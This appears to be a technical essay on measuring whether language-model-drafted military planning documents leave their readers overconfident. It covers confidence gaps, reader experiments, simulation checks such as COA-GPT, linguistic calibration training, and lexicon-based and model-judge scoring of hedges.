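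Claimify, a method that Metropolitansky and Larson built for fact-checking, keeps only claims that someone could verify, so it may discard the forecasts that matter most in a plan. It also drops any sentence whose meaning it cannot settle from the context. A tester of plans should keep these ambiguous sentences and report how many there are, because the commander will read them too.

Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a list item, "Investing in renewable energy sources", which could be advice or a report of what somebody has done. The text above the list usually shows which is meant. Similarly, "Police hold the route" is an assigned task under the heading "Tasks" but an assumption under "Assumptions", so the extractor's input needs to include the headings.

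Once the model has extracted the claims, a second prompt can sort them. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) includes a prompt that separates financial forecasts from established facts about the past. A version for planning documents would need labels for the other four kinds of claim, and a person should check a sample of the results.

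### Three standards and their gaps

Suppose that a tester has a list of claims and has asked readers how likely each one seems after reading the document. There are three things to compare their answers with, and each comparison gives a different gap:

$$G_{\text{frequency}} = \bar{c} - f \qquad G_{\text{model}} = c - u \qquad G_{\text{evidence}} = c - p$$

Here c is the implied confidence in one claim, u is the model's own confidence in that claim, and p is the supported probability. Over many claims, c̄ is the average of c, and f is the share of claims that came true. A positive gap means overconfidence by that standard.

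Measuring the **frequency gap** requires many claims with known outcomes. At a true rate of 70%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points for a sample of 100 independent claims and about 4.5 for 400. Claims from the same scenario are not independent, because one storm can falsify several at once, so the real margin is wider.

An average can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose readers judge fifty claims to be 95% likely and another fifty to be 45% likely, and 70% of each group comes true. The overall gap is zero, yet readers are 25 points too confident about the first group and 25 points too doubtful about the second. The tester should group claims by implied confidence and calculate the gap for each group.

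**The model gap** compares the text with the model's own uncertainty, which a tester can estimate by running the same prompt several times. Bouchard and colleagues test a simple formula for this:

$$u = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e_j$$

The number of extra drafts is m, and e_j is the probability that draft j implies the claim, as judged by a separate language model. Suppose that three of five new drafts also say the police will keep the route open and two say the police may leave. The values of e might be 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05, and their average is u = 0.58. If readers of the original draft are 90% sure of the claim, the gap is 32 percentage points.

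Five extra drafts were usually enough in the tests, which had five models from 2024 and 2025 write biographies and factual summaries. The scores were better for ranking claims than for estimating probabilities. Given one true claim and one false one, the best method for each model and subject scored the true one higher 67% to 80% of the time. But scores from the simple formula differed from the biographies' actual accuracy by an average of 10 to 15 points, so a u of 0.58 shouldn't be read as a 58% chance.

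This formula has two further problems when applied to plans. When models answer from memory, as they did in the study, a detail that appears in only one answer is often invented. But a planning draft may omit the police to save space, and the formula counts that omission as doubt. The drafts can also agree and all be wrong, for instance because they rely on the same bad report.

**The evidence gap** compares the text with the supported probability. It is the only one of the three a reviewer can use to judge a single claim by its evidence, but someone has to decide what that evidence supports.

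The same text can pass one comparison and fail another. Suppose the liaison officer's notes show that the police stayed at their posts in 12 of the last 20 alerts, which supports a probability of about 60%. The model does not use this record and nearly always writes that they will stay, so its own confidence is 95%.

| Wording | Implied confidence | Model gap | Evidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-nation police keep the route open. | 90% | −5 points | +30 points |
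| Host-nation police will probably keep the route open. | 65% | −30 points | +5 points |

The flat sentence accurately reflects the model's confidence but not the evidence. The hedged sentence is far more useful to the commander because it accurately reflects the evidence, even though it misrepresents how confident the model is.

A text can also match the evidence but not the actual frequency. If every packet contains an out-of-date bridge inspection, the evidence might support 85% confidence that a bridge will hold, while only 60% of the bridges do. A draft that leaves readers 85% sure then has an evidence gap of zero and a frequency gap of 25 points. The outdated inspections cause the frequency gap, so replacing the drafting tool would not reduce it.

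Acceptance testing should use the frequency gap, because a buyer needs to know how often readers of the tool's drafts will be wrong. The tester should also calculate the evidence gap on the same claims, to avoid attributing errors caused by bad packets to the tool.

The model gap suits tool development because it needs no known outcomes and can show developers where the wording leaves out doubts that appear when the model answers again. But developers should be careful how they act on it. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the claims from one model's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. They warn that the edited text also seems more confident, because readers can no longer see which points were in doubt. A drafting tool that did this to the evacuation estimate could delete a warning that the police might leave.

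A reviewer with one plan and a few hours should use the evidence gap.

### Where the right answer can come from

**Repeated simulation** gives an outcome for every claim in every course of action. Each run should draw new values for each uncertain factor, such as the weather, the speed of traffic and whether the police stay. Within a run, the same weather should affect both the road and the airfield. A claim's supported probability is the share of runs in which it comes true, although this depends on the values the tester put in.

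**Exercises** involve real people and vehicles, but few units can repeat one often enough to measure how often an outcome occurs. The results may also be too favourable. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, cites the naval writer Wayne Hughes, who found that forces consistently overestimate how well their weapons will perform before they use them in war.

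Past operations have real outcomes. Gallitelli mentions a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991, which is enough to study force ratios and casualties. There are far fewer records of road evacuations that depended on one bridge, so a tester would have to start from a broader group, such as all evacuations under threat, and adjust. The records can also be wrong. In Vietnam, units exaggerated enemy casualties and played down their own.

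**Expert panels** can assess a claim that no simulation covers. The experts should read the packet without the draft, since its wording could influence them, and give their probabilities separately before any discussion. The tester should keep the spread of answers as well as the median, because planners can disagree widely, as those who graded MA-Bench did. If the experts range from 40% to 80%, an implied confidence of 75% is not clearly too high, but 95% is.

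**Synthetic packets** with known uncertainty are the most practical choice for acceptance testing. The tester decides, for example, that the police will leave in 40% of cases and writes evidence to support that figure, such as the record of 20 alerts above. A random draw then determines what happens in each case. Because the tester sets the odds, the supported probability and the long-run frequency agree, and any large gap comes from the draft or its readers. Real evidence is much messier, so a tool that does well on synthetic packets could still do badly with contradictory reports. Testers could adapt MA-Bench's invented packets, which already contain unconfirmed reports, by adding known odds.

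### COA-GPT's experiment

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), from the US Army's research laboratory, was an early attempt to judge a language model's plans by their simulated outcomes. Goecks and Waytowich tested the first version of the platform with two GPT-4 models that are now long out of date. They used a military version of the video game StarCraft II, in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side.

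The model received the mission, a description of the terrain, the type and exact position of every unit on both sides, and, in some versions, an image of the map. It then gave each friendly unit one command, which the unit followed until the battle ended. In other versions, the model revised its plan after one or two rounds of human feedback. The feedback was the same each time and included an instruction to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation.

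A run earned 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 points for each friendly unit lost and each retreat across a bridge. For each version, the researchers generated five courses of action and simulated each one ten times. They compared the results with those of earlier systems trained by reinforcement learning (repeated trial and error in the game) and those of a human expert who played 15 times.

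With text alone and no feedback, COA-GPT had a higher average score than all the earlier AI systems. With an image added, it was about level with them until it received feedback. The best version's average score was 3.4% below the human expert's, although the expert's results varied more. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other systems. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it gave its commands only once, while the expert and the earlier systems could react throughout the battle.

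The experiment shows that a model can write plans that work fairly well in a game, but it doesn't measure overconfidence. The prompt told the model to explain why each course of action was feasible, meaning that it could accomplish the mission within the limits of time, space and resources. Every plan was therefore supposed to come with an argument, written before any simulation, that it could work. The researchers could have compared these arguments with how often the plans succeeded, but they reported average scores and casualties rather than a success rate.

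Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, compares the casualty measures with the body counts of the Vietnam War. He cites a survey in which only 2% of American commanders thought the body count was a good measure of success. A plan that destroys the most enemy units could score well even if a better plan would go around them.

The scoring rule supports his point. If all 16 friendly units cross the river, a run that destroys 10 enemy units and loses 4 friendly ones scores 220, and so does a run that destroys all 17 and loses 11. As published, the rule also gives no points for seizing the objective, which was the purpose of the mission.

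Gallitelli also objects that the simulation leaves out friction and the fog of war, meaning the accidents and bad information that disrupt real operations. This is the more serious problem for measuring confidence, because the game is mostly deterministic and a given plan will tend to do about equally well every time. Its success rate would often be close to 0% or 100%, and "COA 1 will succeed" would look perfectly calibrated for a plan that always works in the game. With so little randomness, the 50 runs of each version also provide little more information than the five plans would.

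His warning that the plans may be overfitted to the simulation is less convincing, because nobody trained the language model on the game. But the feedback was written for this particular map, so the improvement it brought might not appear elsewhere.

Testers can still use simulation in a limited way. Gallitelli accepts that models are useful for working out what forces a task needs, but objects to using them to predict the outcome of a war. If a plan fails in 40% of runs even when the simulation leaves out friction, a text that leaves readers 90% sure of success is almost certainly overconfident. If the plan succeeds in every run, the tester learns much less, because friction could still make it fail.

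### Claims that are hard to check

Only one course of action (COA) is carried out, so nobody finds out whether the others would have worked. Scoring only the chosen COA is misleading, because staffs tend to choose options that look better than they are. Suppose two COAs each have a 60% chance of success, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 15 points too high or too low. If the commander always picks the COA with the higher estimate, the chosen COA's estimate will average 67.5%, which is 7.5 points too high even though the estimates have no overall bias.

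The best method is to simulate every course of action (COA) under the same conditions, including weather and police behaviour. Without a simulation, an expert panel can assess the rejected COAs. Some claims can be checked whichever COA the commander picks, such as claims about the number of evacuees or the state of a bridge that both options use.

The enemy's reaction is harder to deal with. In COA-GPT's experiment, the enemy moved to fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol, and Goecks and Waytowich list a more realistic opponent as future work. *IFPV* (2026) describes a later system that tests candidate plans in adversarial simulation. A tester can also give the enemy several possible responses and report the result for each one. If an armed group could block the evacuation route, COA 1 might succeed 90% of the time when the group stays away and 40% of the time when it acts. With a 30% chance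 that it acts, the overall figure is 75%:

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75$$

But the 30% could rise if the group learns of the plan. A simulation can't establish how a real opponent will behave, so the reviewer should see the 90% and the 40% as well as the average.

When success is loosely defined, it is better to write a precise definition before asking anyone for a probability. "COA 1 succeeds" could mean that all 1,200 evacuees reach the port within 36 hours, that nearly all of them do, or that nobody is killed on the way, and each of these has a different probability. Readers, experts and the simulation must all use the same definition, or their answers can't be compared. "Risk is low" also needs a definition. For example, risk could be the chance that at least one evacuee dies before reaching the port.

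*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes prompts that reject unsuitable forecasting questions, reword the rest to be more specific, and check that each one has a definite answer. The same steps would work for claims taken from a plan. But if a reworded question reveals a doubt that the original text left out, only the people judging the outcome or the evidence should see it.

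Past operations are also difficult to use, because a model's training data may include how they ended. A model that recognises a famous evacuation could write a confident, correct plan without weighing the evidence. Experts who know the outcome have the same problem. Removing the names of people and places helps, but an unusual sequence of events can still identify the operation.

Answers cannot leak into a draft if the scenario is invented or the events have not happened yet. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) generated 150 forecasts in February 2024 and checked them that October. A headquarters could similarly save each dated draft and its packet before an exercise, then score the claims afterward. If the commander changes the plan in the meantime, for instance by sending engineers to strengthen the bridge, the tester should exclude the claims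 affected by the change, because the draft described a different plan.

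## Measuring what readers infer from the text

All three confidence gaps depend on implied confidence, and the most direct way to measure it is to ask readers. They read the planning document, then estimate the probability that each of several related claims is true. Each claim must eventually prove true or false. The average estimate for a claim is the document's implied confidence in it. For the evacuation estimate, the tester can ask about each claim already listed, such as how likely the police are to stay until the last vehicle has passed.

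The readers decide for themselves what "keeps" or "probably" means, so nobody has to define these words in advance. The method also captures the effect of omissions, such as the missing weather, which a count of hedging words would miss.

### Designing a reader test

Readers bring their own beliefs. Most people expect a bridge to hold, and might answer 85% without reading anything. The tester should therefore assign readers at random to two groups, one that sees only the draft and one that sees only the packet. The groups start with similar beliefs, and comparing them splits the evidence gap into two parts:

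$$c - p = (c - k) + (k - p)$$

Suppose the draft's readers put the chance that the police stay at 90% (the implied confidence, c), the packet's readers put it at 70% on average (k), and the evidence supports 60% (the supported probability, p). The evidence gap, c − p, is 30 points. Readers were 10 points too confident even with the evidence in front of them (k − p), and the other 20 points come from the draft (c − k).

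The groups' answers can differ because the packet's readers made a mistake. If they overlook the record of 20 alerts and answer 35%, a draft that leads its readers to answer 60% has helped them avoid that mistake. A small third group that answers the questions without seeing either document will show whether the draft changed its readers' answers.

The questions should be about the event rather than the writing, because "How confident does the writer sound?" measures tone, and a commander can find a text confident without believing it. Readers can learn from a question about flooding that flooding is possible, so the tester should ask about overall success first, then about each claim, and should not let readers change earlier answers. The tester could give half the readers reversed questions, such as the probability that the police leave early, in case people tend to give high numbers whatever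 the question.

Asking readers for numbers can itself make their answers more extreme. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017), 208 national security officials answered 35 questions about foreign affairs, some in percentages and others by choosing from seven phrases running from "remote" to "almost certain". After the researchers converted the phrases into percentages, those answers were 19 points away from 50% on average, compared with 26 points for the numerical answers. The numerical answers were also less accurate, mainly because of the weakest estimators. A reader's 95% may therefore partly reflect how people use a percentage scale. Since both groups in a draft test use the same scale, this should distort c − k less than c − p.

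Training readers before the test would make their answers better calibrated, but the readers would no longer resemble an untrained commander. In a study of 1,894 national security officials, Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. It is safer to explain the scale without further training, unless the commanders who will use the tool get the same training.

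The best readers to test are officers of the rank that will receive the documents. They are hard to recruit, but staff colleges can provide access to them. Friedman and colleagues reached 407 officials through two military education programmes, with a response rate above 95%, and 62% were US lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents. Planners are easier to find than commanders, but they may notice a missing branch that a hurried commander would overlook, so testing them would make the draft look less misleading than it is.

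Lay readers cost even less to recruit. The same study included 3,017 people recruited online, who generally reacted to the experiments as the officials did but were much worse at estimating probabilities. Lay readers can help a tester make a first comparison of two wordings, but an acceptance decision requires testing with officers.

The number of readers needed depends on whether the tester is judging one draft or a tool. If readers' answers to a question have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 11 points with 25 readers in each group and about 5.5 with 100. But testing one draft with 100 readers shows nothing about the next draft, so a test of a tool needs many drafts with a few readers each. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used this approach in the first experiment of *What Large Language Models Know and What People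 Think They Know*, where each participant rated 40 answers from a pool of about 350, giving about five ratings per answer. If a tool's gap varies between drafts with a standard deviation of 20 points, 60 drafts from different scenarios will give the average gap to within about 5 points.

The tester should report both the average confidence readers infer and how much they disagree. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) treats implied confidence as a Beta distribution, a curve over probabilities from 0 to 1. Its mean is the typical reading, and its concentration shows how closely readers agree. Two sentences can both average 70%, one because everybody answers about 70% and the other because half the readers answer 95% and half 45%. The second sentence is more dangerous because nobody knows which way a given commander will read it. A Beta curve has at most one peak between the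 ends of the scale and would merge the two groups, so the raw answers are worth plotting too.

### Linguistic calibration

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) formally defines calibration in terms of a text's readers. A reader sees a text z and a question x, and makes a forecast f(x, z), which gives a probability to each possible answer. The model that wrote the text is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. The strictest version requires the probabilities of all possible answers to be calibrated. Because the definition depends on the reader, the same model can be calibrated for a sceptical colonel but overconfident for a trusting one.

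The researchers' tests use a weaker version that looks only at the answer the reader considers most likely:

$$\Pr(\text{top answer is correct} \mid \text{reader gives it probability } \beta) = \beta$$

A check that compares readers' confidence in their top answers with how often those answers are right can miss optimism on yes/no questions about a plan. Suppose that in one set of cases readers are 80% sure the police will stay, and the police stay in 70% of them. In a second set of the same size, readers are 80% sure the police will leave, and the police leave in 90%. Readers are too optimistic in both sets, because they overestimate the chance that the police will stay by 10 points. But across the two sets their top answers are right 80% of the time, which matches their confidence, so the check shows no error. Testers should score the probability that readers give to the claim itself, in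 this case that the police will stay.

Band and colleagues then trained a model to meet the definition. They used Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They turned trivia questions into requests for a paragraph on the subject, and Llama wrote eight paragraphs for each request.
2. Another model, Claude 2, merged the eight into one paragraph and stated a confidence for each claim based on how many of the eight contained it. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these summaries, so that it learned to write statements of confidence.
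3. Llama wrote new paragraphs, and a simulated reader used each one to forecast the answer to the original trivia question. Llama's reward was, in essence, the logarithm of the probability that this reader gave to the correct answer. Reinforcement learning made well-rewarded paragraphs more likely.

If the reader gives the correct answer 75%, the reward is about −0.3, and if the reader gives it 5%, the reward is about −3.0. A paragraph that states a wrong answer without hedging scores very badly, because its reader assigns almost no probability to the right one. The trained model learned to divide probability among possible answers. When asked which book has a boy hiding in a barrel of apples, it gave *Treasure Island* 75% and *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%.

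The baseline was the same Llama model trained only to be accurate. The table gives the share of correct answers, followed by the calibration error in percentage points. To calculate this error, the researchers grouped forecasts by confidence and averaged the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Test | Readers | Trained for accuracy | Trained for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
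| Trivia | People | 60% correct, error 40 | 60% correct, error 12 |
| Trivia | Simulated | 63% correct, error 37 | 65% correct, error 11 |
| School and college science | Simulated | 56% correct, error 44 | 57% correct, error 21 |
| Biomedicine | Simulated | 38% correct, error 62 | 39% correct, error 34 |
| Biographies | Simulated | 40% correct, error 60 | 47% correct, error 27 |

On trivia, the training removed more than two-thirds of the calibration error without reducing accuracy. It helped less on subjects the model had not trained on, and military plans differ from trivia more than any of those subjects do. The scores are out of date, since nobody would now draft an estimate with Llama 2 7B, but the definition and the test for it are still useful.

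The human readers had unusual instructions to interpret each paragraph literally and ignore what they already knew. With the accuracy-trained model, whose paragraphs stated no confidence, 60% of answers were correct and the calibration error was 40 points, so readers treated practically every answer as 100% certain. A tester who copies these instructions will probably get a figure near 100% for every bare assertion. That is a fair measure of the literal meaning, but a commander who reads "The river bridge carries the convoy" doesn't usually conclude that failure is impossible.

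### Can a model stand in for the reader?

A simulated reader is a language model that reads the draft and answers the questions a human reader would be asked, rather than rating the wording. It is by far the cheapest option, and Band and colleagues give some evidence on how well it works. On the paragraphs from the calibrated model, Claude 2's confidence figures had a correlation of 0.63 with people's. Two people who read the same paragraph agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.89 on a small sample.

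Even the figure of 0.63 may be too high. The researchers chose 15 readers from 117 candidates by testing them on unambiguous examples. They later dropped five of the 15, along with their answers, because their agreement with Claude had fallen sharply. This was meant to catch careless work, but it could also remove people who honestly read the text differently. Many of the confidence statements were also percentages, which leave little to interpret and are easier to agree on than a sentence like "The bridge should carry the convoy."

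Claude 2 is several generations old, and a current model may match human readers better. The tester can check this by giving officers and the simulated reader the same sample of drafts, including flat and hedged versions of the same estimate. The simulated reader's answers should be close to the officers' average for each version and should shift by a similar amount between versions. The simulated reader may well read more carefully than officers do. If it accounts for the weather unprompted and answers 60% where busy officers answer 90%, the test will miss most of the draft's overconfidence. Using the same model to write and read the draft carries the opposite risk, because a model that left out the weather when writing may also miss it when reading.

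### What people infer from a model's explanations

The fullest evidence on how people read confident model prose comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who tested 301 people in the United States. In the first experiment, participants saw a question and a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They could not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Two older models answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

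| Calibration error, in points | Model's own confidence | Readers of ordinary explanations | Readers of explanations matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |

Readers were clearly too confident with the two older models, but with GPT-4o mini they were only slightly worse calibrated than the model itself. The researchers also deliberately included many questions that were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from. Readers had no way of knowing this, and would probably have looked less overconfident on an ordinary mix of questions. A test of planning drafts should therefore include easy and hard claims in about the same proportions as real drafts.

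For all three models, readers were also poor at telling good answers from bad ones. The models' own confidence contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the readers. When a correct answer was compared with an incorrect one, the model's confidence was higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the correct answer only 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

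In the second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the longest had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. Readers' confidence closely followed the wording. They were also more confident when the explanations were longer, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

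This length effect can distort a comparison between an unhedged draft and a hedged one. The added caveats should lower readers' confidence, but they also lengthen the text, which may raise it, so the tester should keep the two versions about equally long. The effect also gives some reason to worry about the long intelligence summaries from the staff college experiment. But Steyvers and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to longer, open-ended text, and a 20-page summary is far outside the range they tested.

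For the last column of the table, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low figure. They chose the cut-off points that worked best on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be in a new test. For GPT-3.5, however, the average error across all the cut-offs they tried was about 20 points, below the 26 for ordinary explanations. Better calibration did not help participants choose better answers, because few of them knew the subjects. Commanders can do more with a warning. If they read that the police may leave, they can order a branch plan even when they cannot find out whether the police will go.

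*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, a later paper from 2025, suggests that the problem occurs in more than one language. A multinational headquarters therefore has reason to include readers from several countries in its tests.

### The case for decisive prose

Many officers would object that commanders need decisive prose because they have to choose, often quickly, and a page of doubts encourages delay. Experienced commanders also know that staffs oversell their plans, and they discount what they read. If so, unhedged wording does little harm, and a test with inexperienced readers exaggerates the problem.

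Even a flatly worded text is linguistically calibrated for a commander who discounts it correctly, but the discount has to be right for each claim. Suppose the evidence supports 90% for the bridge and 50% for the police, and the estimate states both flatly. A commander who first reads each statement as 90% likely and then takes off 20 points will believe 70% in each case. The average is correct, but the commander is too worried about the bridge and not worried enough about the police, and may send the engineers to the wrong place.

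Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study had trouble telling which answers to doubt, and ordinary explanations barely helped. However, these participants were lay people judging unfamiliar systems. A commander who has worked with the same staff for a year may know that the logistics officer is always optimistic and the engineer never is. A new drafting tool has no such record, and a model update can make an existing record useless.

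At least one decision maker did not discount at all. *Value of Precision*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, reports that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy gave it "a fair chance of success". The report's author expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable. This is a single case, and it is evidence against vague hedges as much as against flat assertion.

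There is better evidence on readers' willingness to delay. In another experiment by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, officials read about a proposed operation and used seven-point scales to rate their support for going ahead and for waiting for more information. The chances of success and the risks appeared either as words ("likely") or as numbers ("65 percent"). Among 199 officials who considered a hostage rescue, average support for going ahead was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers. Average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers.

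Precise odds therefore made these officials more cautious, as the objection predicts, though on average they still favoured the raid. In the study's other group of 208 officials, who considered three kinds of operation, giving numbers lowered support by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. Every version mentioned the uncertainty, so the experiment compares two ways of expressing it and can't show how readers respond when a text omits it. The experiment also can't show whether the added caution was wise, because the raid was invented and had no outcome.

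The objection also confuses how firmly a staff recommends a plan with how likely the plan is to succeed. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success". The recommendation was firm, but it left open whether the best prospect was a good one. A staff could write: "COA 1 is recommended. It has about a 60% chance of getting everyone to the port in time. The main doubt is whether the police stay." This recommendation is just as clear, and the commander can see from it where the plan needs a branch.

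None of these experiments was a direct test. Such a test would give commanders flat, hedged and numerical versions of the same estimates, some from their own staff and some from an unfamiliar tool. It would record the probability they gave each claim and the orders they issued. If commanders discount flat claims well, their probabilities for those claims should match the evidence for each one. If stated doubts paralyse them, they should delay more often with the hedged and numerical versions, even when the evidence favours acting at once.

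## Scoring the wording automatically

A tester with thousands of drafts cannot find enough officers to read them all, so two automatic methods estimate implied confidence from the wording. A lexicon lists hedges with the probability readers attach to each one. A model judge rates how sure a whole sentence sounds. Readers can react to an omission, such as missing weather information, but neither method can.

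### Building a lexicon of hedges

A simple lexicon might list "probably" at 70% and "possibly" at 40%. Readers disagree about such words, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* gives each hedge a Beta distribution instead of a single number. The researchers built their lexicon in four steps:

1. They asked language models for hedges covering the whole range, from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt".
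2. For each hedge, a model wrote 20 sentences by adding it to statements that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home". Knowledge of the facts therefore could not affect the ratings.
3. Three small models rated each sentence three times, from 0 to 100, for the confidence it expressed. This gave up to 180 ratings per hedge.
4. The researchers fitted a Beta distribution to the ratings.

The distribution can be worked out from the mean μ and the variance v of the ratings, once they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

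$$\kappa = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{v} - 1 \qquad \alpha = \mu\kappa \qquad \beta = (1-\mu)\kappa$$

Here κ is the concentration, which rises as the ratings agree more closely. The researchers used this method for single answers and maximum likelihood, a related method, for the lexicon. If ratings of "should carry" average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, κ is 20 and the curve is Beta(14, 6). If the standard deviation is 0.20, the mean stays the same but κ falls to about 4. With that much disagreement, a writer who wants to be understood would do better to choose another word.

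The spread in this lexicon shows how much three models disagreed across sentences and repeated ratings, which may differ from how much officers disagree. It would be better to ask officers to rate the hedges, and there are few enough common ones to cover in a single session at a staff college.

A word search alone is also too crude for military prose. "May" can grant permission, "should" can state a duty, and "most likely enemy course of action" is a standard label that planners use regardless of how confident they are. A search for "certain" would match "not certain" too. A lexicon works only if an earlier step identifies whether each word is a hedge and which claim it applies to.

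### Using a model as the judge

A model judge can take the whole sentence into account. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, used one to extract the claim from an answer and score its "decisiveness" from 0 to 1. Decisiveness is their term for implied confidence, which they define as the probability someone would assign to the claim from the answer alone.

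Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, trained models to rate a slightly different quality, assertiveness, from 0 to 10, using 800 texts that people had rated. Assertiveness is closer to tone than to what readers believe.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses a prompt that tells the judge to score confidence from 0 to 100 on tone and wording alone, ignoring what it knows about the subject. Random guesses should score near 0, while strong certainty and any sentence without a hedge should score near 100. A sentence that firmly declines to answer for lack of information should also score near 100. In a plan, "The packet does not show whether the police will stay" would therefore count as highly confident, and adding honest warnings could raise a draft's average score. The tester should instead give the judge a specific claim,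 such as "the police will stay", and ask how likely the text makes it seem.

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tried several judges and prompts before choosing Gemini 2.0 Flash with a revised prompt. The table compares these judges with people. A rank correlation of 1 means the judge orders texts as people do, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Judge | Human ratings | Rank correlation |
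|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues' method, as retested for *MetaFaith* | Survey ratings of the hedges in 300 short answers | 0.06 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | The same | 0.64 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 800 longer texts | 0.66 |
| Ghafouri and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o | Ratings by 467 people of a model's explanations | 0.59 |
| The three small models that rated the lexicon | Ratings of statements with common hedges | 0.85 |

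The 0.06 figure is surprising because Yona and colleagues had found that their scores generally agreed with the same survey. They compared the average score for each hedge, which smooths out errors on single answers and may explain part of the difference. A tester who scores individual claims needs a judge that scores single sentences accurately.

The higher figures are probably slightly inflated. Liu and colleagues chose their judge because it did best on these comparisons. The three small models were prompted with human ratings of common hedges from the same earlier study as the test.

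Judges also agree less with people on fine distinctions than they do overall. Ghafouri and colleagues had people rate explanations in less assertive, ordinary and more assertive versions. The judge's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.59 across all three versions, but at only 0.05 among the less assertive ones. Correlations usually fall when the texts are similar, but this one almost disappeared. The judge's scores separated firm texts from hesitant ones but hardly distinguished between hesitant texts, so in a plan they might not reflect the difference between "may" and "probably".

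Unfamiliar kinds of text cause further errors. The 800 texts came from five sources, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and science writing. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on four of the sources and tested it on the fifth, its average error was 1.08 on a standardised scale. Liu and colleagues' judge, which had no such training, had an average error of 0.64 on the full set, which they describe as comparable to the fine-tuned model's result on familiar sources. None of the five sources resembles a staff estimate, so a tester should expect an error closer to 1.08 until a check with officers shows otherwise.

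Very small models are risky judges because they may miss expressions of doubt. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) added "possibly" and "certainly" to factual statements and measured how the models' confidence changed. They describe the smaller models as "semantically blind" to expressions of doubt. A headquarters that has to run its judge on a laptop should check whether the judge can tell hedged statements from confident ones.

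### Sentences with no hedge

A lexicon has nothing to look up in "The river bridge carries the convoy." None of the six sentences in the evacuation estimate contains a hedge, so the lexicon returns no value for the entire document, although its certainty is the problem. Each method treats the bridge sentence differently (the 90% and 85% are invented):

| Method | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicon alone | None | There is no hedge to look up |
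| Judge told to treat unhedged sentences as certain | Near 100% | The prompt requires it |
| Lexicon with a default taken from readers | 90% | Officers gave similar sentences 90% on average |
| "No hedge" treated as a marker | 85% | This is the model's average confidence in its own unhedged sentences |

Leaving these sentences out of the score is the worst choice, because a draft with nine bare assertions and one "possibly" would be scored only on the "possibly" and would look very cautious.

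Scoring every unhedged statement at 100% overstates the confidence a commander infers from it, as does asking readers to take the text literally. This scoring also gives "The bridge is 200 metres long" the same value as "Host-nation police keep the route open", although most officers would probably trust the measurement more than the forecast.

A default based on readers' answers is better. The tester can show officers a sample of bare assertions, sorted into reported facts, assumptions and forecasts, and use the average answer for each kind. If answers within one kind vary widely, no single default will work, and a simulated reader that accounts for each sentence's subject is a better choice.

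Unlike the others, the last method in the table measures how sure the model is when it writes without a hedge. This is useful for measuring the model gap, but it doesn't show what a reader infers.

A text can also express doubt without a hedge. "If the port closes, evacuees move to the airfield" implies that the port might close. Yona and colleagues excluded such implicit doubt and scored only explicit hedges. A tester who does the same will rate plans with many branches as more confident than readers find them.

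### Faithfulness to the model's own uncertainty

Yona and colleagues built their judge to find out whether a model's wording matches its own confidence. They call this match faithfulness. For an answer with N claims, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |c_i - u_i|$$

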